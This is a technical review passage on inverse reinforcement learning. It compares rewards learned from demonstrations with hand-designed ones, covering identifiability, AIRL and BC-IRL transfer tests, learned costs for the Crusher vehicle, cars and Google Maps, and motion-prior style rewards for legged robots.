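In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) addressed the question more generally. They worked out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data exactly the same, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward the same. A data source is good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

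| Data, in unlimited quantity | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of an expert who errs as in the maximum-entropy model | Potential-based shaping, and redistribution among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
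| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, down to single steps | Rewards for impossible steps |

When the reward is used to train an optimal policy in the same environment, the ambiguity in the first row is harmless by definition, and so is the ambiguity in the other three rows. Error-free comparisons are the exception. Suppose the farmer ranks a quick arrival above a slow one, and a slow one above getting stuck. If these are worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, a route that arrives quickly three times in four and otherwise gets stuck is worth 7.5, less than a sure slow arrival. If they are worth 10, 5 and 0, the risky route is better. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which route is better. Noisy comparisons can distinguish the two cases, because people confuse outcomes more often when they are close in value, but only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

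Redistributing reward among next states without changing the average leaves behaviour the same in the original environment, but can cause harmful behaviour when the odds of reaching those states change. Suppose a step into the mud traps the robot one time in four, and the true reward is −4 if it gets trapped and 0 if it gets through. The average is −1. A reward of 8 for getting trapped and −4 for getting through also averages −1, so the farmer's behaviour would be the same. If rain raises the chance of getting trapped to three in four, the true average drops to −3, but the other reward's average rises to 5, and a robot trained on it heads for the mud.

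Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's dynamics differ between the two environments, for any average value we choose, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. They conclude that data of this kind are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, but shaping can still cause problems, as the button example shows.

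### Separating the goal from the way to reach it

AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, learns a shaping term alongside its reward g, and the designer keeps only g. Since g depends only on the state, it can't reward an action itself, such as pressing a button. Fu and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a reward that leads to the right policy under every possible set of dynamics must depend only on the state.

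Besides g depending only on the state, the dynamics must also link all the states to one another, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same starting state.

A chessboard without this property shows why it matters. Suppose a robot must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white. With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of −1 on black squares and 0.9 on white ones gives every walk that starts on black a discounted total of −1. Adding this reward to the true one therefore doesn't change the expert's behaviour, and an algorithm could recover it as part of g. If a later version of the robot can stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9. If the original robot could have stood still, the demonstrations would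 have ruled this reward out. Fu and colleagues note that adding such an option in every state satisfies the condition, provided the agent can get from any state to any other.

Many useful rewards also violate AIRL's assumption that the true reward depends only on the state, for instance by penalising the energy that each action uses.

In a small test with 16 states, four actions and random dynamics, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while a version that also depended on actions recovered a shaped one. Fu and colleagues then ran two larger transfer tests. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a maze, and the gap in the wall moved to the other side after the algorithm had learned the reward. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The researchers trained new policies on the recovered rewards in the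 changed environments and measured the policies' true reward, averaged over five runs.

| Training in the changed environment | Maze with a moved gap | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| None (policy copied with GAIL) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true reward, which was written by hand for each environment. The reward on states and actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, while the other two methods didn't get it moving forwards at all. The true reward still led to a much higher score for the ant. The hand-written reward therefore worked clearly better in one test and about as well in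 the other, but this comparison favours it because the same reward was used to calculate the scores.

A state-only reward can also lower performance when conditions stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that depended on states and actions but 892 with a state-only one. On a swimming task, the two scored the same. An adversarial version of guided cost learning did badly in both transfer tests even with a state-only reward, because it had failed to learn the original tasks well.

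*Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) tested whether a learned reward works on new levels in environments where a program generates the levels. The expert gave demonstrations on a small, fixed set of levels, and a modified version of AIRL learned a reward from them. New policies trained on that reward performed nearly as well as the expert on levels well outside that set.

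### Rewards for places the expert never went

An expert who always acts optimally may visit only a few of the states she could reach. In the rest, the reward can be almost anything, as long as a detour from the states she visits would never earn more total reward. This becomes a problem when a new policy has to start in one of the unvisited states.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that maximum-entropy methods tend to give high rewards along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low rewards elsewhere. In one task, an agent had to move to the centre of a plane, and the four demonstrations each started from a different corner. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, so an agent that started between the arms got no indication of which way to go.

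Their own method evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The algorithm first improves the policy a little on the current reward. It then compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states and calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update. Finally, it adjusts the reward so that the next update brings the policy closer to the expert. The policy explores many places during training, so the reward has to be informative there too. In the four-corner task, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

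Szot and colleagues then tested the rewards by retraining, using both the original starting positions and new ones that didn't overlap with them. They measured the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better.

| Method | Policy learned alongside the reward | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
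| Maximum-entropy IRL, computed exactly | None | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

These are averages over only three runs, and the standard error of AIRL's 0.53 is 0.78, so the last column is weak evidence by itself. AIRL's reward also improved with 15 million training steps instead of 5 million, and the new policy then ended 0.08 from the goal. The X-shaped reward peaked near the centre, but it was hard to learn from, much like a sparse reward.

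A test with a simulated robot arm gave clearer results. The demonstrations covered goals inside a cube with 0.2 m sides, and the hardest test drew goals from a cube with 0.55 m sides, about 20 times the volume. New policies trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on the AIRL reward. Without further training, a behavioural clone succeeded 35% of the time and a GAIL policy 37%. In this test, retraining on AIRL's reward was therefore no better than reusing a copied policy, even though it required a new round of reinforcement learning.

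Szot and colleagues also compared their learned reward with two hand-written ones, which few IRL papers do. They used a harder version of the navigation task, with an obstacle between the agent and the goal. The sparse hand-written reward was given only for reaching the goal, and the dense one for each reduction in the straight-line distance to it. Policies trained on the dense reward did best, followed by those trained on the learned reward. Policies trained on the sparse reward got no closer to the goal.

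The dense reward, which did best in this comparison, is the undiscounted change in a potential equal to minus the distance. It is therefore essentially potential-based shaping, and it took one line to write. The learned reward needed 100 demonstrations and 15 million training steps. However, the comparison covered only one simulated task, and the designer knew the goal's position, which strongly favours hand design. On a task where nobody can write down the distance to success, the relevant hand-written alternative may be the sparse reward, which the learned reward beat.

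### Training again from scratch

The row for guided cost learning shows that the learned reward failed even when conditions hadn't changed. The policy trained alongside the reward ended exactly at the goal, but a new policy trained on the finished reward from the same starting positions ended far away. BC-IRL had a milder version of this problem in the obstacle task, where the distance rose from 0.08 to 0.62, though the new policy had only a third as many training steps.

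McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They demonstrated it in small grid-like problems and in continuous control, and found that its severity can depend on the reward model's design and on which trajectories are in the dataset. They warn that evaluating only the policy trained alongside the reward may hide the problem, and they call for more tests that train a new policy from scratch.

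A likely explanation is that the reward changes while the policy learns. It discourages one set of bad actions early in training and another set later. By the end, the reward needs to be accurate only for behaviour close to the trained policy's. A new policy starts by making the early mistakes again, and the final reward may no longer discourage them.

McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from human preferences between trajectories, not from demonstrations. The guided cost learning result suggests that IRL has the same weakness, but it may be more or less common there.

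Later work shows that the failure can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a flawed hand-written reward and corrects it using human preferences. New policies trained on the corrected rewards with different random seeds were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as during the correction, a sensible precaution that wouldn't be necessary with an accurate reward.

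*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent retraining results for IRL. Its method, LFIRL, never trains a policy while it learns the reward, so the two can't adapt to each other. LFIRL first fits a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into an expert-like action through many small corrections. These corrections show how the expert's log-probability changes as an action changes. In the maximum-entropy model, the Q-value changes in the same way, so LFIRL can recover Q-values from the corrections.

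But this fixes the Q-values only up to an unknown number for each state, which is Cao and colleagues' arbitrary function v again. LFIRL sets these numbers by keeping the implied rewards small from step to step and by setting the value of final states to zero. The zero value follows from the definition of a final state, but keeping the rewards small is a rule of thumb, much like the size penalty in Ng and Russell's original algorithm. Without the step of setting these numbers, results got worse on all the tested tasks.

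To evaluate the rewards, they trained new policies on them in PointMaze, where an agent navigates mazes of three sizes, and in Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four subtasks. LFIRL was the best or close to the best in most settings, measured by success rate in the mazes and completed subtasks in the kitchen. It also learned the kitchen reward faster, in 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for the fastest alternative and 9.6 for AIRL.

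These policies ran in the original environments, so the results show that LFIRL's rewards still work when policies are retrained, but not that they transfer to new environments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones. The average correlation over six tasks was 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn, although IQ-Learn's developers had reported strong correlations on other benchmarks. A designer may not need a high correlation, because potential-based shaping can make a reward correlate poorly with the true one without changing the best policy.

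### Choosing one reward from the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, address the case where a designer has no second environment and no reason to think that the reward depends only on the state. They sort existing methods by how they choose from the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrations. Most methods take whichever compatible reward the algorithm happens to find, which works well only if that reward is close to the true one. Cautious methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. A third group chooses the policy that does best on average over the set.

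Suppose three rewards fit the farmer's driving equally well, and a new field has two possible routes.

| Route | Value under reward 1 | Under reward 2 | Under reward 3 | Average | Largest loss against the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Long | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 3 |

An algorithm takes the short route if it happens to find reward 1 or 2, and the long route if it finds reward 3. The cautious method takes the long route, and the averaging method takes the short one.

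Finding the policy with the best average return is generally much easier than finding the cautious one. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under their average, called the *centroid* of the set. The planner therefore needs to solve only one problem, using the centroid as the reward.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. A common choice is to let each reward value vary between −1 and 1 and weight all combinations equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen. They propose weights that remove this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average, which their algorithm estimates from recorded demonstrations alone.

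The centroid is a reasonable default, but it can't make up for missing evidence. In the hallway, the average of the two candidate rewards gives 0.5 for pressing "right" and 0.5 for entering room R. After the swap, either button gives 0.5, so the agent has no reason to choose the correct one. A single demonstration with the new controls would show which reward is correct.

If the robot stays in the field where the farmer recorded her drives, any reward that makes the same actions optimal there is good enough, provided a new policy can be trained on it. If the mud will move, she can't choose between the candidate rewards by how well they fit her driving, because they all fit equally well, and the robot's performance depends on which one the algorithm happens to return. She would then do better to spend an afternoon driving in a second field than to record more drives in the first.

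## Do learned cost functions beat hand-tuned ones on vehicles?

Engineers can replace a self-driving vehicle's hand-tuned reward with one learned from demonstrations without changing its sensors, planner or motors. Vehicle planners usually work with a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and choose the path with the lowest total cost. One of the most detailed comparisons of hand-tuned and learned costs comes from Crusher, an off-road vehicle used in a Carnegie Mellon University project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

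Crusher can cross steep slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Most such ground is neither clearly passable nor clearly impassable, so the planner needs a cost for each patch. These costs determine, for example, how far Crusher will drive through bushes to avoid a small ditch. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) calls designing such costs by hand one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics.

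### How LEARCH finds a cost function

Crusher's planner divides the ground into a grid. Each cell has a list of features, such as the height of objects and the density of vegetation, and the cost function turns these into one positive number. The algorithm LEARCH (for "learning to search") finds a cost function from paths that an expert has driven, or drawn on a map. It starts with the same cost everywhere and repeats four steps:

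1. For each example, plan the cheapest path between the same two endpoints under the current costs.
2. For each kind of ground, count how often the planned paths cross it and how often the expert's paths do.
3. Fit a regressor, a model that predicts a number from the features. Its target is +1 for ground that the planner crossed more often and −1 for ground that the expert crossed more often, with more weight on larger differences.
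4. Multiply the cost of each cell by exp(ηR), where R is the regressor's output and η is a step size.

The last step raises the cost where the planner went and lowers it where the expert went. Suppose an expert drives around a thicket over 10 cells of grass, although the straight path has only 4 cells of grass and 3 of bushes. If every cell costs 1, the straight path costs 7 and the expert's costs 10, so the planner goes straight. If the regressor gives +1 for bushes and −1 for grass, and η is 0.3, one round changes the cost of bushes to 1.35 and the cost of grass to 0.74. The planner still goes straight, because that path costs 7.0 and the expert's costs 7.4. After a second round the paths cost 7.7 and 5.5, and the planner goes around.

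During training, LEARCH also lowers the cost of places off the expert's path, so the expert's path has to beat the alternatives by a margin. Without the margin, zero cost everywhere would be consistent with any path, a problem much like the one Ng and Russell identified with all-zero rewards.

Human examples cause a further problem when they are longer than necessary. If the expert crosses 12 cells of grass where 10 would do, no positive cost for grass gives the longer path a lower total cost. Each round of training then lowers the cost of grass further, which worsens the fit to other examples. Silver and colleagues corrected this by giving the +1 and −1 targets equal total weight, so that they cancel on uniform ground. The correction made little difference with computer-generated paths but clearly improved results with hand-drawn ones. Letting the algorithm shift each example within a narrow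 corridor also helped by smoothing out small wobbles.

### Costs from overhead images

Before a run, Crusher receives a cost map based on satellite or aerial data. To make one by hand, engineers trained a classifier to label the terrain and then chose a cost for each class. With LEARCH, an expert drew example paths on the map instead.

Silver and colleagues compared learned and hand-tuned cost maps on a site of about 60 km². A team member who hadn't helped develop the overhead costs drew a separate set of test paths. They scored each map by its validation loss, which is 0 when the planned path follows the drawn one and approaches 1 when it is far away. The learned map's loss was 23% lower than the hand-tuned map's.

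They also timed the work on a 2 km² site. One version combined the methods by learning the costs of the five terrain classes.

| Method | Expert's time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the terrain, set costs by hand | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Classify the terrain, learn the costs | 52 minutes | 0.52 |
| Learn costs from all the features | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

Learning the five costs instead of setting them by hand reduced the loss by 0.04. Dropping the classification reduced it by another 0.09, so most of the improvement on this site came from information that the engineers had discarded to keep hand tuning manageable. LEARCH also cut the time needed to prepare a map for a full field test from one or two days by hand to one or two hours, not counting the processing of raw images that both methods needed.

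Validation loss favours the learned map because it measures agreement with a person's paths. In the field tests, Silver and colleagues instead added up the cost of the ground Crusher crossed, according to its onboard sensors. Crusher drove each of two courses once with each map. The onboard cost function was hand-made at the time.

| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total onboard cost | Highest cost at any point |
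|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, hand-made map | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| First course, learned map | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Second course, hand-made map | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second course, learned map | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further, but its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. This is stronger evidence than the validation loss because the total cost was computed with a hand-made cost function. If each stretch between waypoints counts as a separate trial, the improvement in average cost is significant at the 5% level and the improvement in speed at the 10% level. On the second course, the hand-made map led Crusher over a worse spot than any it met without a map, although the map still reduced the total cost.

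### Costs from the vehicle's own sensors

The onboard cost function was much harder to beat. Engineers had redesigned and retuned it for more than three years. Their records list 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters, not counting those they tried and rejected. Silver and colleagues estimate that this work took hundreds of hours or more.

To learn a replacement, the team had operators drive Crusher by remote control over about 3 km in total, which took a few hours spread over several months. They stored the raw sensor data as well as the paths, so whenever engineers changed the perception software, they could recompute the features and learn a new cost function without new driving.

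These figures are somewhat biased in LEARCH's favor. It started with a perception system the team had already spent years developing, and the few hours don't include the research behind the algorithm. But another project could reuse the algorithm, whereas hand tuning has to continue whenever the features or the terrain change.

Silver and colleagues then compared the hand-made function with three learned ones, which differed in how the researchers had used Crusher's two planners during training. The *global planner* finds a path all the way to the goal but ignores how tightly the vehicle can turn. The *local planner* steers the vehicle, choosing among short manoeuvres that the vehicle can perform.

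This difference affects how high an obstacle's cost must be. Suppose that avoiding a tree adds 2 to the cost of the global planner's path but 6 to the local planner's, because the local planner has to swerve widely. If LEARCH trains with the global planner, a cost of 3 for the tree is enough to reproduce the expert's detour. On the vehicle, the local planner would drive into the tree, because hitting it adds only 3 and avoiding it adds 6.

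Crusher drove 295 stretches between waypoints with each of the four cost functions, covering more than 150 km in total. Scoring the runs with any one of these functions would have been unfair to the others, so the researchers recorded safety stops and several measures of how the vehicle moved.

| Cost function | Safety stops per stretch | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Average turning rate (degrees/s) | Average motor current (A) |
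|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.027 | 3.24 | 6.56 | 7.53 |
| Learned with the global planner | 0.054 | 3.34 | 4.96 | 7.11 |
| Learned with the local planner | 0.034 | 3.28 | 5.93 | 7.35 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted examples | 0.030 | 3.39 | 5.08 | 7.02 |

Training with the wrong planner doubled the rate of safety stops. Of the learned cost functions, the one in the last row did best. To train it, Silver and colleagues replaced each piece of the demonstration with the closest manoeuvre the local planner could perform, because the planner often couldn't reproduce an expert's path in a single manoeuvre. With this cost function, Crusher drove faster than with the hand-tuned one, turned and reversed less, and drew less motor current.

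Silver and colleagues found no significant difference in safety stops between the hand-made function and either of those learned with the local planner, but there were too few stops to show that the functions are equally safe. Over 295 stretches, the rates of 0.027 and 0.030 per stretch correspond to 8 and 9 stops. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the true rates runs from 0.4 to 2.9, so the learned function could be considerably safer or more dangerous than the hand-made one.

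Learning therefore improved quality and saved labour for the overhead maps, but mostly saved labour for the onboard costs. A likely reason is that engineers made an overhead map in a day or two, but had tuned the onboard costs for three years, which left less to improve.

These experiments covered preferences between kinds of terrain. In *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012), the same researchers later applied the approach to preferences between manoeuvres. They report that it performed better than hand tuning and took less expert time, both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

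### Cars in car parks and on roads

A planner for a car has to trade off terms such as smoothness and distance from obstacles. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, inferred these trade-offs from a few demonstrated trajectories and used them to steer a robotic car around a car park. Their main argument for learning the trade-offs is that it saves labour.

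*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), a Volkswagen study, compared learned cost-function weights with an expert's. The planner considered about 4,000 possible motions per planning cycle and scored them on 12 features, including acceleration, distance from the lane centre and distance from the kerb. A motion-planning expert set the weights by hand, and maximum-entropy IRL then adjusted them to fit human driving. On test routes, the average distance between the planner's choice and the human's path fell by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curves. When the algorithm started from random weights, the distance fell by 73% and 43%, but from a much worse starting point.

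The 22% improvement probably overstates the advantage of learning. The expert had tuned one set of weights for general driving, while the algorithm learned separate sets for straights and curves. Some of the improvement may come from this specialisation, which an expert could also have tried. The tests also replayed recordings of static scenes and returned the car to the human's position after every planning cycle, so small errors could not build up. They measured similarity to a human driver, not safety or comfort.

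The planner in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) also drove in real traffic. The company Motional trained it on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, without lane changes. At each moment, hand-written code proposes 50 to 150 trajectories and removes any that could lead to a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard. A neural network trained with maximum-entropy IRL scores the rest.

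Phan-Minh and colleagues compared the learned planner in simulation with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. Even without the safety filter, the learned planner had a lower collision rate (0.003 against 0.005) and about half the error relative to the human's path, but a lower comfort score (0.83 against 0.90). With the filter, its collision rate fell to 0.001 and its comfort score to 0.82. Which planner ranks higher depends on whether safety or comfort matters more. The study didn't test the learned cost function against a hand-tuned one in the same planner, and the other vehicles in the simulation repeated their recorded movements without reacting to the car.

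The learned scores also relied heavily on hand-designed features. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time-to-collision estimate from the network's inputs, the collision rate in a separate test rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. This showed that a learned cost could work in dense traffic, but no hand-tuned planner drove the same route. These road studies date from 2019 and 2022, so they can't establish how learned costs compare with hand-tuned ones in current driving systems.

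### Routes in Google Maps

Choosing a route is a simpler problem than controlling a car, and the evidence is on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learned costs for a worldwide road network from 110 million recorded trips. It used a recovered reward instead of a copied policy because a reward gives each road segment one cost, which Google can store and use for any destination, while a policy would have to run at every step of every request.

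The hand-tuned baseline was predicted travel time plus penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. All the learned versions started from this baseline. The main measure was how often the suggested route exactly matched the driver's route on trips from dates outside the training data. The researchers tried many versions in nine metropolitan areas, then trained the best one worldwide.

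Most of the versions below used a new algorithm, RHIP. It treats a driver's next few choices as probabilistic, as maximum-entropy IRL does, but assumes the driver then takes the highest-reward route. With a horizon of ten steps, it was more accurate than maximum-entropy IRL and trained 70% faster.

| Cost function for driving | Exact matches, nine areas | Exact matches, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 38.9% |
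| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| Linear, learned with LEARCH | 42.4% | – |
| Linear, learned with RHIP | 45.5% | – |
| Neural network, learned with RHIP | 46.3% | – |
| Neural network plus a value for each road segment, learned with RHIP | 50.3% | 49.6% |

The worldwide model exactly matched about 16% more routes than the hand-tuned costs. This is a strict test, since a single different turn counts as a failure. The overlap between the suggested and actual routes rose by only about 4%, from 0.691 to 0.721.

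The linear LEARCH model did slightly worse than the hand-tuned costs it started from. LEARCH looks for costs that give each driver's route the lowest total cost, which works less well when drivers are inconsistent. The methods that treat drivers' choices as probabilistic did better with the same kind of linear model.

The largest improvement came from giving each road segment its own adjustable value. The full model had 360 million parameters, far more than anyone could tune by hand. Some of the learned values corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The hand-tuned costs sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, while the learned value for that segment restored the normal route. Part of the 16% gain therefore comes from correcting map data rather than from better modeling of drivers' preferences, and the published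 figures don't separate the two.

Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports a 16–24% improvement in global match rate. The upper figure is for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, and comes from the metropolitan tests because two-wheeler data were unavailable worldwide. It also reflects a weaker baseline, since the hand-tuned penalties matched 44.8% of two-wheeler routes, slightly fewer than the 45.1% matched using travel time alone.

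Agreement with human behaviour is a more reasonable goal here than in most of the other comparisons, since a navigation app is supposed to suggest routes that people want to take. But the recorded trips came from people already using navigation, so some may reflect the app's earlier suggestions. According to the paper, even after filtering, the model will learn some costs that don't match travellers' true preferences. Models trained on one region were also less accurate in others, so trips from one region can't fully replace trips from another.

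## Do rewards learned from motion data beat hand-designed ones on legged robots?

Researchers usually write the task reward for legged robots by hand and learn only a *style reward* from motion data. Recordings of a dog in a motion-capture studio show how a four-legged animal moves, which engineers find hard to put into a formula. But the recordings can't supply a robot's whole reward, because the dog wasn't following the speed commands a robot has to follow. A navigation app, by contrast, can learn its reward from recorded trips because the drivers were doing the task the app advises on.

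### A classifier that scores movement

The usual method is Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 to animate simulated characters. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied it to a real four-legged robot. Like GAIL, AMP trains a classifier alongside the policy. GAIL's classifier looks at a state and an action, but recordings of a dog contain no motor commands, so AMP's classifier D looks at two successive states, s and s′. It learns to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the robot's motion by minimising

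E_recorded[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_robot[(D(s, s′) + 1)²] + (w/2) E_recorded[‖∇D(s, s′)‖²].

The last term penalises steep changes in the classifier's output around the recorded motion, which makes training oscillate less. The style reward is then

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D(s, s′) − 1)²).

A movement that passes as the dog's (D = 1) earns 1, one that the classifier can't place (D = 0) earns 0.75, and one that is clearly the robot's (D = −1) earns 0. Escontrela and colleagues added this to a hand-written task reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate:

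r = 0.35 r_task + 0.65 r_style.

The weights determine how much speed accuracy the robot gives up for style. Suppose the speed part of the task reward is 1 at the commanded speed and falls exponentially with the error. Running 0.1 m/s too slowly lowers that part to 0.90 and the total reward by 0.033. A gain of 0.05 in the style reward offsets this loss, so under the best policy the robot may run slightly off the commanded speed if that makes it move more like the dog.

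The style reward therefore replaces only part of the hand-designed reward. Like the reward from GAIL's classifier, it isn't a recovered reward in the strict sense, because if the robot matched the dog exactly, every movement would earn the same 0.75.

### Four and a half seconds of dog motion

Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion data from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, and adapted the poses to a Unitree A1 robot's body. They compared the style reward with a hand-designed one from an earlier system, which had 13 terms besides those for following commands, mostly penalties for things such as high torques, abrupt actions or collisions. They also trained a third policy on the task reward alone.

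They measured *cost of transport*, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to cover the same distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, style reward | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Actual speed, hand-designed reward | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Actual speed, task reward alone | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
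| Cost of transport, style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-designed reward | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, task reward alone | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The style reward cut the cost of transport by 21–32% compared with the hand-designed reward. Both policies missed the commanded speed by 0.06 m/s on average, with the style policy running too slowly and the hand-designed one too fast. The slower running probably doesn't explain the reduction, because the hand-designed policy's cost of transport hardly changes between 0.8 and 1.6 m/s.

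The policy trained on the task reward alone followed the commanded speed best, but it did so by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which worked only because the simulator models such contacts inaccurately. Escontrela and colleagues considered this policy too dangerous to run on the real robot. The style policy ran on the real robot and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, much as a dog would.

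Escontrela and colleagues attribute the saving to evolution, which has made dogs efficient movers. But none of the 13 terms in the hand-designed reward penalised mechanical power directly, so the reward did not directly target the measure they used to compare the policies.

### Does the energy saving hold on other robots?

In one later comparison, a hand-designed reward produced the more energy-efficient policy. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, used 4.5 seconds of dog motion to train Husky, a simulated four-legged robot with propellers at its knees. On flat ground at 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s, the policy with a style reward learned from that motion had a cost of transport of 1.63, 1.22 and 1.06. The policy with a hand-designed reward had a cost of 1.08, 0.89 and 0.83, and its cost was also lower on rough ground.

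This comparison of the two rewards is confounded because the hand-designed policy could observe the body's velocity and the style policy couldn't. A dog's gait may also be poorly suited to a robot with propellers on its knees. Still, the result shows that imitating dog motion doesn't guarantee an efficient robot. Wang and colleagues argue that recordings capture how an animal's limbs move but not how its body absorbs impacts. They added a hand-written term that rewards leg positions in which the joints can give way when a foot lands. At 1 m/s, the term cut energy use by 18% for the style policy and 11% for the hand-designed one, which remained more efficient.

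Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, ran a more careful test on a Unitree G1 humanoid. All their policies trained on the same 14-term hand-written reward. Some also received a style reward learned from 127 clips of people walking. Others trained with simulated gravity tilted, as if the robot were walking downhill, and with a penalty when joints added energy. The researchers removed both well before training ended.

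The style policies walked more slowly than the others, and cost of transport depends on speed, so Choi and colleagues compared episodes at matching actual speeds. The results below are for forward walking, averaged over three training runs.

| Addition to the hand-written reward | Cost of transport | Speed error (m/s) | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
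| Style reward | 0.498 | 0.256 | 16% |
| Temporary programme | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.6% |

The style reward alone lowered the cost by about 12%, but it more than doubled the speed error and left the robot stuck in about one episode in six. The cost figure excludes episodes in which the robot barely moved, which makes the style policy look better than it was. On the real robot, the style reward lowered the cost by 10% walking forwards, 19% backwards and 17% sideways. Those figures come from only one policy of each kind and a few walks, but the cost fell in all three directions, as it did in simulation.

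The saving came with straighter legs and a change in how much work each joint did. The knee's share of the positive work in the main leg joints fell from 31% to 17%, close to the human range. The ankle's share doubled to 11%, still far below the 40–50% in people. The robot has no tendons to store and return energy as a person's do, so copying human movements can't reproduce all of a person's efficiency.

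### Would an energy penalty do the same job?

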